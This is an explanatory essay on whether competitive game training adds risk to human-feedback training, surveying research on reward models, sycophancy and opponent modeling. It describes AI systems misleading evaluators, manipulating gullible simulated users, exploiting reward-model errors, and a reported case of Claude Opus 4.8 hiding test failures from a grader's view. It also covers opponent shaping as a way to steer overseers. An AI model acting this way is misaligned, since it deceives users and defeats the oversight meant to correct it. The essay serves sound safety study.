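# Does competitive training add risk when human-feedback training already rewards modeling the evaluator?

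## The two kinds of training and the question of added risk

Large language models learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. Developers then turn them into assistants through further stages of training, called post-training. One established method is human-feedback training, in which the model learns to produce answers that people, or a program imitating people, rate highly. Competitive training, a more recent addition for language models, rewards a model for beating other agents whose interests conflict with its own, in games or negotiations.

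Human-feedback training and competitive training both reward a model for anticipating someone else. This matters to anyone who worries that a capable model might learn to predict its overseers, the people who check and correct it, and exploit what they miss. Some argue that human-feedback training already teaches most of this skill, so adding competitive training changes little. Others answer that competition rewards something different, gaining from another party's false beliefs.

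### From comparisons to a reward

A model trained only to predict the next word makes a poor assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore begin by training the model to imitate well-written question-and-answer exchanges. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe.

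Annotators then read two answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though the next step commonly keeps only which answer was preferred, not by how much. Developers ask for comparisons because telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing a good one. The preferred answer can still be wrong, such as when both answers contain the same mistake and the annotator picks the clearer one.

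A second language model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Its output is a single number r for each answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices the annotators really made, which in practice means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Only differences count here. Add ten points to every answer and the probabilities stay as they were, so a score never certifies an answer as good; it ranks the answer against others as the annotators would. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement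 Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the reward model as an imitation of the evaluators, and they point out that a language model can exploit the gap between what is good and what evaluators rate well.

In the last step the language model writes answers to a further supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm maximises

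average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model at the start of training. The KL term measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalised. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on certain kinds of text. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that strong optimisation pushes a model toward answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data, where the score no longer reflects quality.

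In the standard set-up, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. The reward model stays fixed while the language model trains against it, although developers often repeat the whole cycle with new comparisons.

Some developers vary this method by letting another language model do the comparing, which is cheaper and carries that model's biases into the reward. Others drop the pairs and train on ordinary users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on user ratings with simulated users who gave single responses a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Companies get such ratings for free, but they usually have to pay annotators for comparisons. Using these ratings also changes the evaluator from a hired annotator to someone with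 a stake in the conversation.

By 2026, human feedback was only one part of post-training. Lambert lists it alongside imitation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A program can check the outcome of a game in the same way.

### Winning as the reward

Hidden-role games such as Werewolf show how competitive training works. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the rest are villagers who try to find them by talking and voting. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained small models on three such games, with four to six players each. In their main set-up, the model in training takes one seat, frozen earlier copies of it play its teammates, and Google's Gemma-3-27B plays the other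 side. The researchers run eight full games with the same roles and compare the results. They then update the model to make its turns in won games more likely and its turns in lost games less likely.

Apart from a penalty for output in the wrong format, the reward depends on who won and not on the speeches themselves, so a villager's sound deduction and a werewolf's successful lie earn the same credit. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, used a similar reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and rotated the model through the roles. They state that the hidden side is rewarded, depending on the game, for surviving, "misleading the group, or causing the wrong collective decision".

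In these games, code applies the rules and computes the score, so flattery can't influence it. This is a large part of why He and colleagues propose games as an alternative to language-model judges, which a model can learn to fool. The parties who can hold false beliefs are the players. In human-feedback training, by contrast, they are the people who give the score or whose past judgments the reward model imitates.

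Gemma-3-27B is a fixed opponent in this experiment, meaning that it does not learn while the other model trains against it. A model can beat a fixed opponent by finding a pattern in its play and exploiting it repeatedly. In self-play, the model plays against copies or versions of itself. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one set of parameters plays both roles in a two-player game, and a line in the prompt specifies the role. Whenever the model improves in one role, it faces a stronger opponent in the other, so no weakness remains exploitable for long.

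Most two-player games of this kind are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. They note that the reward averaged over both seats is always zero, however well the model plays, which leaves nothing to maximise. Their update therefore treats each seat in turn as the learner and the other seat's moves as part of the environment. Self-play also extends to games with more than two players. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model plays everyone on both sides of Werewolf.

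A reward model that does not change during a training run is "fixed" in the same sense as Gemma-3-27B, and a language model can exploit its tendencies too. But it is an opponent only in a loose sense, because an annotator loses nothing by approving a helpful answer, whereas in a zero-sum game the model's reward always comes at the other player's expense.

### Predicting a verdict, profiting from an error

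A home seller repaints her yellow kitchen white because she has noticed that buyers like white kitchens. She has predicted the buyer's judgment, and he gets a kitchen he likes. The roof also leaks, but the buyer never checked the attic and assumes the roof is sound. The seller realises this, says nothing and collects the full price. If the buyer knew everything, he would still pay more for the white kitchen, but he would not pay full price for a house with a leaking roof.

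Evaluator modeling is the first of these skills applied to whoever scores a model in training. It means representing what an evaluator knows, believes and prefers well enough to predict the verdict. Wang and colleagues use the phrase for a more worrying case, in which a model has come to treat the evaluator as an object separate from the task. The plain meaning also covers the white kitchen and innocent cases such as a model knowing that its readers prefer short answers.

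The leaking roof is a case of belief exploitation, which means gaining reward because another party's belief is wrong or incomplete. The definition applies no matter who caused the error, so it covers the seller, who didn't lie about the roof but gained from the buyer's ignorance.

Human-feedback training can reward belief exploitation as well as evaluator modeling, and competitive training does not always reward belief exploitation. In one task from Williams and colleagues, an assistant tries to book a ticket and fails, but the simulated user cannot see the failure. If the assistant reports success, it can get a thumbs up that rests entirely on a false belief, even though it has no rival. Many games, on the other hand, reward no false belief at all. In noughts and crosses, both players see the whole board, and a player can win by making two threats at once against an opponent who understands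 the position one move too late. The two sides dispute how regularly each kind of training rewards belief exploitation, and whether a habit learned in one setting appears in the other.

Opponent modeling, the counterpart of evaluator modeling in a game, means representing another player's information, beliefs and likely moves in order to choose one's own moves. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests models with a two-choice version of hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins a round by matching the hider's choice and the hider wins by avoiding a match. The opponents are simple programs, some with explicit beliefs that the researchers can read exactly. The researchers can therefore score separately how often a model wins, how well it predicts the opponent's next move and how well it tracks the opponent's beliefs. Against a program that repeats a choice after a win and switches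 after a loss, a player can win often by spotting the pattern, even though the program has no beliefs to track. A high win rate after game training is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model has learned anything about other minds.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish "social reading", inferring hidden facts about players from how they behave, from "social influence", shaping what those players believe and decide. Belief exploitation can draw on either. For example, a seller could use social reading to notice that the buyer has not seen the attic, or social influence to keep him out of it.

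### What "added" risk means

Let R(feedback) stand for the risk that a model will exploit its overseers after human-feedback training alone, and R(feedback + competition) for the same risk when the model has had competitive training as well. Then

marginal risk = R(feedback + competition) − R(feedback)

Company policies use the term "marginal risk". In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research group GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) define it as a difference from a baseline and contrast it with absolute risk, the total. They consider the difference easier to measure, since catastrophes are rare and their absolute probability is very hard to estimate. Their baselines include human performance, the technology of an earlier year and a competitor's model. For competitive training, the baseline is the same model with the same human-feedback training and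 no competition. However, a model that goes on to play thousands of games has also had more training overall, and part of a change in its behaviour may come from that.

Even if human-feedback training already teaches models to manipulate their evaluators, it doesn't follow that competition adds little risk, though this inference is common. The risk from feedback training alone, R(feedback), doesn't determine how much competition adds to it. As an illustration, if R(feedback) is 0.30, R(feedback + competition) might be 0.31 or 0.60. If R is a probability, the total cannot exceed 1, which limits how much competition can add. But this limit forces the addition to be small only when the existing risk is close to 1, and then the total risk is high anyway.

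Competitive training would add little risk if it taught a model little that human-feedback training had not already taught it, but such an overlap would have to be shown with its own evidence. The two might also amplify each other, in which case a high starting risk would come with a large addition. If game outcomes replaced some scoring by judges that models can fool, as He and colleagues suggest they might, the combined risk could conceivably be lower. Competitive training would then be replacing part of the existing training signal, though, and not only adding to it.

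A small difference in risk can also mislead because small increases add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper on AI developers' safety policies, describes how each new model can look safe compared with the last one while the total risk rises to an unacceptable level. The same could happen with stages of training if a developer approves each stage because it adds little risk to the one before and never assesses the total.

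No canonical paper sets out the dispute, and both positions draw on arguments made for other purposes. Casper and colleagues wrote to catalogue the flaws of human-feedback training and improve oversight of it. Liu and colleagues used zero-sum games to make models better at reasoning, and He and colleagues aimed to improve models' social skills. The worry that competition makes models cunning appears in online discussions of AI safety, usually in a few lines and without an experiment. Anyone who cites Casper and colleagues to show that competition adds little risk, or the game papers to show that it adds a lot, is using their findings for a purpose they were not designed to serve.

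## The case that training on approval already teaches models to model their evaluators

The argument that competition adds little has five steps:

1. Human-feedback training makes an answer more likely the more its evaluators approve of it.
2. Approval depends on what the evaluators know, believe and prefer, and not only on how good the answer is.
3. Training therefore favours a policy (the model seen as a rule for choosing answers) that tracks what the evaluators know, believe and prefer.
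4. The evaluators are the overseers themselves, or people and programs standing in for them, so the model can use what it has learned on its overseers directly.
5. Competitive training therefore adds little risk that the model will learn to model and exploit its overseers.

Human-feedback training rewards approval by definition. It is hard to dispute that approval depends on what evaluators know, since an annotator who can't see a bug will approve the program that contains it.

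Most of the argument's force comes from step 4. A model trained on approval has practised from the start on judgments like those of an engineer reading a progress report. Skill at deceiving Gemma-3-27B in Werewolf becomes dangerous to that engineer only if it carries over from the game to progress reports.

The argument is weakest at the word "tracks" in step 3, which is ambiguous. The model might represent its evaluators and work out what they will miss, or it might only have kept the habits that they failed to punish. The argument requires the first, but much of the evidence fits either.

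### Cotra's training game

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the fullest early version of the argument in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She worried that a model would play the "training game" by working out how its training assigns reward and then pursuing that reward. She explained the reasoning step by step in a March 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours.

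The case starts with situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is a machine-learning model, that a particular company is training it, and that the people there like some behaviours and dislike others. Cotra expected developers to instil this on purpose because it makes an assistant more useful. For example, a model that knows when its training data ends can warn a user that it has missed later news. She compared the process to learning arithmetic, where early models had memorised that 2+2=4 but could not reliably carry the tens, while later ones seemed to have learned the rules. A model that faces many different questions about itself would likewise do better by understanding its situation than by memorising answers, and training would reinforce that understanding because it earns reward.

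Cotra also expected models to understand people well, and she thought human preferences were no harder to learn than physics. She thought a capable robot cook would know that the family would be displeased to come home and find it had cooked their cat because there was no ham in the fridge, which is how some people imagine the danger. She worried that a model with a good grasp of human psychology could deceive people deliberately.

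Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that being honest only when someone can check takes extra computation, because the model must keep working out when that is. If such a model earns no more reward than one that is always honest, he asked, why wouldn't training settle on the simpler one? Cotra replied that the selectively honest model does earn more. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing good code within a fixed computing budget. If the model secretly runs some of its experiments on another team's budget, the code improves and the model still appears to be within its own budget, so it gets more reward.

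She illustrated the possible results with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, judging the candidates only by interviews and work trials. A "Saint" performs well because she cares about the child. A "Sycophant" wants the child's praise and will hide poor quarterly results to get it. A "Schemer" has other plans for the fortune and behaves well until he controls it. The child can easily prefer the Sycophant's cheerful report to the Saint's honest one.

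*Scheming AIs* (2023) defines training-gaming more strictly, as when a model understands the process that trains it and explicitly aims at some part of how that process assigns reward, such as a high rating from the reward model. The aim is "terminal" if the model values the rating for its own sake, as the Sycophant does, and "instrumental" if the rating serves another goal, as it does for the Schemer. This definition requires more than modeling the evaluator, because a model could predict a verdict accurately without making the verdict its goal.

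Cotra's account doesn't involve an opponent. Wiblin doubted that a model that plays StarCraft 2 well has any situational awareness. His example only weakly supports the view that competition is not the main factor, because a program built for StarCraft hasn't been trained on any text about companies, training or reward, while a language model has been trained on a great deal of it before playing its first game.

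In 2023 the argument was still mostly a prediction. Cotra guessed that models of the time had only memorised answers about themselves. The blogger ArtirKel objected that knowing about the world in general is very different from inferring that you are an agent in training. He could imagine a system that did general-purpose science without any concept of itself. Cotra agreed that developers could build such a system if they tried, but she thought the easiest approach would produce one that did have a concept of itself.

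### Wrong answers that people accept

Early evidence concerned sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues concluded in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that it was a general behaviour of AI assistants and that human preference judgments were probably part of the cause. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found that scores depended on answer order and favoured particular models' styles.

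People may not fall for the answers that a biased reward model encourages. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human evaluators do. In the paper's reading task, the model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models in separate runs. One imitated human verdicts on such arguments, and the other had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models.

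The researchers had no large collection of human verdicts for their programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program by writing 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available for each problem.

They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. The table gives the change in how often they approved an output, and the false-positive rate, which is how often they accepted a wrong output.

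| Task and training reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The headline increases of 24% for reading and 18% for programming are in percentage points, and the relative increases are both more than 50%. The evaluators had not become careless either. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones.

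Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

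Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correctness, to separate the effect of rewarding what looks right from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than they had under the approval-like rewards. On the reading task, the evaluators often chose "unsure", because the model had not been trained to make its explanations persuasive.

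Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward model never received the story, and the model in training received only a shortened version, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Neither model could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward little except a convincing argument.

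Chandna and colleagues repeated the run that used the general reward model, with a newer language model and the full story. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, instead of falling as it had before. When they removed most of the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it still did not fall as the reward rose. They checked only this one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human evaluators often lack information too.

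Evaluators of difficult work do lack information, and the reading experiment shows what training can produce when nobody in the process can check an answer. But it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a well-built system, and its 24-point result shouldn't be quoted as an estimate of that. The programming result is more reliable because the story problem does not affect it. However, the code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may by itself have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training with annotators.

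### When the model knows who is judging

Users reveal more about themselves than annotators do. In one set-up from Williams and colleagues, simulated users tell a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. The researchers made some of these users "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging the urge, and gave them background descriptions that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the therapist. The other users rewarded sound advice.

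Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It also did this when the users' descriptions distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility. The researchers let another version of the model reason in a private scratchpad about pairs of users who were identical except for the traits that distinguished the groups. It reasoned differently about the two users in each pair, and it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

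The team also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the ticket-booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

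This result is better evidence of evaluator modeling than a general increase in flattery, because the model's behaviour depended on who was judging. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers had deliberately included an exploitable minority among them. The model could also have learned a fairly simple rule for matching replies to users' backgrounds, without representing anything the users believed.

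Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will score its answer, so it can exploit only mistakes that annotators make on average. The exception is an annotator who talks with the model before rating it. Standard human-feedback training therefore rewards a model for learning what evaluators in general tend to miss, but much less for working out what one particular person believes.

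A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

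OpenAI's decision to launch the new version of GPT-4o also bears on the claim that evaluators stand in for overseers. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it went ahead anyway, partly because users in a small trial liked the new version. The same kind of approval that had shaped the model also helped persuade the people responsible for checking it. This could happen without GPT-4o intending it or representing the testers at all. "Training on approval" also covers methods with quite different effects, since one reward signal had held sycophancy down while another seems to have increased it.

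### A model taught its evaluator's mistakes

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) told a model what its evaluator got wrong by training it on invented documents. These described 52 errors in reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, and it also exploited the other five.

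*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. After training on the documents, the model wrote several answers to each of many ordinary prompts. The researchers scored each answer by how many of the errors it exploited, then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They used 46 errors and removed any example that involved the five they had held out. The model still exploited the held-out errors more often than before. A model trained only to imitate the high-scoring answers carried the behaviour over to the held-out errors less well.

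They also found a feature, a recurring pattern of activity inside the finished model, that was active when the model added a film recommendation, put unnecessary decimal places in a number or exploited various other errors. The same feature was active when the model read the documents describing the errors. This suggests that the model had linked these behaviours to what it had read about reward models, although the feature also responded to unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

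Separately rewarded habits can't explain why the model exploited the five held-out errors, because it had never been rewarded for doing so. It had to combine what it had read about the evaluator with a general tendency to produce what the evaluator would rate highly. However, the researchers had supplied that information and then selected for the tendency. Their experiment shows that a language model can use knowledge of an evaluator in this way, but not that ordinary training on approval would lead it to acquire that knowledge or use it.

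### Graders in the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8

The best public source on signs of unintended evaluator modeling is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model. Anthropic used an automated system to review several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. In about 0.1% of the training episodes, or a few hundred in this sample, the model tried to work out what would please a grader, even where that departed from the purpose of the task.

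Sometimes the model chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In other cases it worked out the scoring formula from a published baseline score and optimised for the formula, or presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown was wrong. In an informal comparison, Anthropic's staff found more mentions of graders, checkers and hidden tests than they remembered from earlier models.

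Some of the speculation arose in tasks with no mention of grading. One task asked an early version of the model to add a post to a business's social media schedule. While deciding whether to add a signature, the model listed what "the grader" would probably check, including a discount code, a link and the absence of hashtags. Another task asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model considered whether the grader's clock might be set earlier than its own, and didn't ask the user about the date. This is evaluator modeling in the full sense, because the model was reasoning about how the evaluator's information differed from its own.

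In a case from Anthropic's internal use, a language-model grader read the last 400 kilobytes of each session and sent Opus 4.8 a message to keep working if it found failing tests. The model opened the script that produced these messages and concluded that the grader was wrong to reject its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and generated enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic described attempts to get past graders as very rare, but in this one the model both represented what the evaluator could see and planned how to exploit the limits of its view.

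Written reasoning may reveal only some of this. Anthropic also used an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions to examine tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5% of them, it found signs that the model was thinking about a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's written output had mentioned one. A second check classified 0.5% of all episodes as "exploitative", meaning that the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic did not trust the method to give precise rates, and the 0.5% includes episodes in which the prompt had mentioned grading.

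Anthropic called the trend concerning but found no increase in unwanted behaviour. For example, when asked to summarise flawed coding work, the final version of Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic also saw no clear examples of such open speculation in the final version. But an AI reviewer asked to check the assessment noted that none of the tests specifically targeted training-gaming, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have had better measurements.

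These findings are evidence that a model can come to represent its evaluators without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that training on human approval is the cause. Many of the graders Opus 4.8 imagined were automatic checks on a task, and Anthropic did not separate the effects of the different kinds of training the model had received.

### Exploiting evaluators without representing them

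Reinforcement learning can lead a language model to make mistakes that its evaluators miss, without requiring the model to represent the evaluators or their beliefs. If evaluators consistently miss a certain kind of mistake, answers containing it earn more reward than they should and become more likely. Stick insects came to deceive birds in much the same way, without knowing anything about them. Birds ate the insects they noticed, and those that looked more like twigs survived to breed.

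*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with unnecessary spacing. A language model could learn to add spaces simply because they raised its score. This would not involve anyone holding a false belief, and the habit would be of little use for deceiving an overseer.

The same explanation fits much of the stronger evidence. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing easy tests, and a program that passes easy tests will tend to pass them whoever writes them. The model therefore need not have learned to predict the tests that evaluators write, though Wen and colleagues suggest it may have. GPT-4o's flattery could likewise have been a general change in tone that users happened to reward.

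Researchers could distinguish a learned habit from a representation of what the evaluator knows by changing what the evaluator knows, letting the model find out, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Suppose an annotator who normally sees only the final answer can now see the full record of the work. A model with only a habit of glossing over failures would continue to do so, while a model that represents the annotator's knowledge would do so only when the annotator could not see the failures. The targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiment comes closer to this standard than a general rise in flattery does, although the users differed in their traits and preferences, not in what they knew. Opus 4.8's attempt to push text out of a grader's view comes closer still, but it is a single incident.

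The claim that no transfer is needed also weakens as programs do more of the scoring. What a model learns about a script that searches for hashtags doesn't obviously help it mislead an engineer. If a script evaluates the model and a person oversees it, the skill has to carry over from the script to the person, just as it would from a Werewolf game.

The evidence that human-feedback training can reward misleading behaviour is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it routinely teaches models to represent what their evaluators believe. If this training mostly teaches habits that work on the average annotator, competitive training could still add a lot of risk, because those habits will stop working on an opponent that learns.

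## The case that competition rewards exploiting what others believe

People who think competitive training adds substantial risk can accept most of the evidence about human-feedback training. They argue that an annotator usually wants a good answer, so a model can often win approval by giving one, whereas a poker player profits when opponents misjudge the cards. On this view, human-feedback training rewards exploiting evaluators' beliefs only where evaluators make mistakes, while many competitive games reward exploiting opponents' beliefs all the time.

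The argument that competition adds risk rests on four features of the games involved: players have conflicting interests, hold private information, face opponents who adapt, and interact over many turns.

### What a contest adds

Annotators and an honest model both benefit when the annotators judge correctly, so a developer can help both by giving annotators better tools for finding mistakes. In a zero-sum game, no change can help both players, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, think it plausible that competition favoured dishonesty, aggression and spite in human evolution, and that it could favour similar traits in AI systems. They see the same danger when developers select agents by their performance relative to others, because each agent then gains when another fails, even if the task itself is not competitive.

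A player in a competitive game has a reason to deceive only if it knows something its opponent doesn't. Noughts and crosses gives no such reason, because both players see the whole board. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called Trust-and-Split, in which players do have private information. In each round, two players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth ten points to the player with the winning hand and one point to the other. The players each send one message and then propose how many coins to take, so a player that lies about its hand may persuade the other to ask for less.

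When researchers trained a small Qwen model against a frozen GPT-5 nano, the Qwen model sometimes misstated whose hand was higher and took more of the coins, though they ran this experiment only once. In self-play, models reported their hands honestly and then demanded everything. Lying would probably have gained them nothing, because the other player would have demanded everything regardless. Lying about private information is therefore useful only if the other player acts on what it is told.

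An opponent that learns may stop falling for a trick. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) gives a small example. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent opens by taking two, and the player takes two more. With four stones left, the opponent can force a win by taking one but loses if it takes two. The player may win this way several times, but each game gives the opponent another chance to learn the right reply, so past wins overstate the player's chance of winning the next game.

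Lyu and Xu calculate how much practice a player needs before it can rely on such a strategy. Let q be the win rate the player requires, Δ the margin by which the strategy starts above q, and ε the acceptable risk of choosing a strategy that has already fallen below q. Up to a constant factor, the number of practice games is

q(1 − q) · log(1/ε) / Δ² if the opponent is known never to change

q(1 − q) / (ε · Δ²) if the opponent might adapt

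Cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the practice needed by 1.5 against the unchanging opponent, but by 10 against one that might adapt. The strategy may well stop working before the practice is over. The player must also make its stopping time partly random, because an opponent that could predict when practice would end could correct its mistake just beforehand.

A player therefore gains little by relying on a single trick against an opponent that learns. A player that can work out what its current opponent expects loses less when one trick fails, so the reply's supporters think adaptive opponents favour this general skill. *Search Self-play* (2025) gives some support from a milder contest, in which one model sets tasks and another solves them. Against a fixed task-setter, the solver's reward soon levelled off near 0.9. When both models learned, the tasks got harder as the solver improved,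 and this version achieved the best average results.

Playing against an opponent that learns doesn't guarantee a general skill, however. In *PillagerBench* (2025), an agent built on language models played 20 consecutive rounds of a Minecraft team game against an identical copy of itself. It went from 3 points ahead of the game's built-in opponents to 5.2 points behind them, because it had specialised in beating its own strategies.

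The many turns of a game also let a player test what others believe. A werewolf can accuse a villager, see who agrees, drop the accusation if nobody does, and return to the players who seemed easiest to persuade. In standard human-feedback training, the model gives a single answer and so can't test beliefs this way, but a chatbot that users rate after a long conversation can.

Games with all four features give a model a reason to exploit beliefs, but the model may win in other ways or learn little. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents optimised only for victory drift towards deception. However, Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding wins alone did not reliably improve play in hidden-role games. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) concludes that agents can have high win rates without deceiving.

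### Shaping what an opponent learns

The furthest form of the skill is opponent shaping, in which an agent models how its own actions will change what another agent learns. An ordinary learner treats its opponent as fixed. It adjusts its parameters θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward when the opponent has parameters θ₂. A 2018 method called LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, instead increases

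V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the opponent's next learning step will make. That change depends on how the first agent plays, so the agent can choose its play partly to bring about a change it will profit from. LOLA has to assume that it knows the opponent's learning rule. Later methods drop this assumption and let the shaper learn from experience how its opponents respond.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the idea to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. In one experiment, two copies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One copy was an ordinary learner that updated its parameters after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five of its opponent's updates, and its reward was its total payoff over that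 whole period. It could therefore profit from changing the opponent's habits early and exploiting them later.

Two ordinary learners ended up defecting, and each earned 1 point per round. The shaper earned 3.96 and held its opponent to 0.10, less than the opponent would have earned by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which two ordinary learners roughly broke even, the shaper won almost every round. When the researchers gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode's moves but no reason to shape its opponent, the effect did not appear.

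Shaping can also benefit both players. In the stag hunt, where two hunters do best if they trust each other to go after the larger animal, a shaper raised the average reward from 1.30 to 3.96 for both. Piche and colleagues used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment to train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a move according to its advantage, which is how much better than average it turned out for the player. Advantage Alignment replaces the player's advantage at time t, A₁(t), with

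A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where the sum runs over the player's earlier moves k, A₂(t) is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ gives less weight to moves further apart in time. If the game has gone well for the player so far, the sum is positive and training reinforces moves that help the other player. If it has gone badly, training reinforces moves that hurt the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, the result was tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in return. A new model trained against a fixed opponent of this kind in Trust-and-Split learned to cooperate, although similar training against GPT-5 nano had taught a model to exploit it.

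Opponent shaping is a concern for oversight because overseers learn too. Developers revise their tests and retrain their reward models in response to what a model does, and a model skilled at shaping might steer those revisions through its behavior. Neither experiment tested this, and both built shaping into the training, which ordinary self-play does not do. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment, the players had only two legal moves and could not talk. The shaper may have learned how its opponent's habits change without representing anything like a belief.

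### Competition and the origins of deception

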